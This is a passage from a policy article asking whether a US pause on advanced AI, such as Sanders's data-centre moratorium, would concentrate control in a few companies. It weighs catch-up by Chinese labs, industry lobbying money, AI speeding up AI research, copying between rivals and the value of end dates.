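A pause in the United States alone would also give Chinese companies time to catch up, and they might take the lead. This would make the world market less concentrated at first, because a second group of companies would reach the top. It would concentrate control only if the Chinese companies then moved far ahead while the American ones waited. Sanders's ban on exports of computing hardware might slow the Chinese companies, but an agreement with China would slow them far more.

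### Could racing concentrate it faster?

Supporters of a pause reply that a few companies are already taking control. A Brookings commentary quotes Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, who both warn that large technology companies have too much power. It also describes how the industry uses money to gain political influence. Leading the Future, a group that supports AI-friendly candidates, began with $140 million, reportedly including $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Guardrails Alliance, which employees of AI companies organised in response, relies on small donations.

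The more worrying argument is that AI may start to speed up AI research. Suppose a leading company is one year's work ahead of its rival. If its better models let it do 1.5 years' work each year while the rival does 1.2, the gap grows to 1.9 years' work after three years. If the company also keeps its best models private, the rival can't study or copy them. According to Hashim, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks that AI able to improve itself without human help might arrive in 2027. On this view, racing could leave one company or government far ahead of everyone else.

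But the lead may not last. Rivals hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and train their models on the answers of better ones. If copying let the second company work as fast as the first, it would stay one year's work behind, but at the higher speed it could do that work in eight months. So far, several companies have stayed close together at the top, which is some evidence that no single company will pull far ahead. For most of that time, though, people still did nearly all the research, so the next few years may be different.

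Nobody has tried a national pause on advanced AI, so neither side has direct evidence about whether one would concentrate control. The risk depends heavily on details that lawmakers can still change, such as whether the pause covers the armed forces and models that companies use only internally, and when it ends. Lawmakers would have much less influence over a company's lead if they waited until it had already pulled ahead.

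An end date would be an especially useful safeguard. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding, but Sanders's data-centre moratorium would continue until Congress acted. If the freeze profited the owners of existing data centres, they would have a strong reason to lobby against the laws needed to end it.
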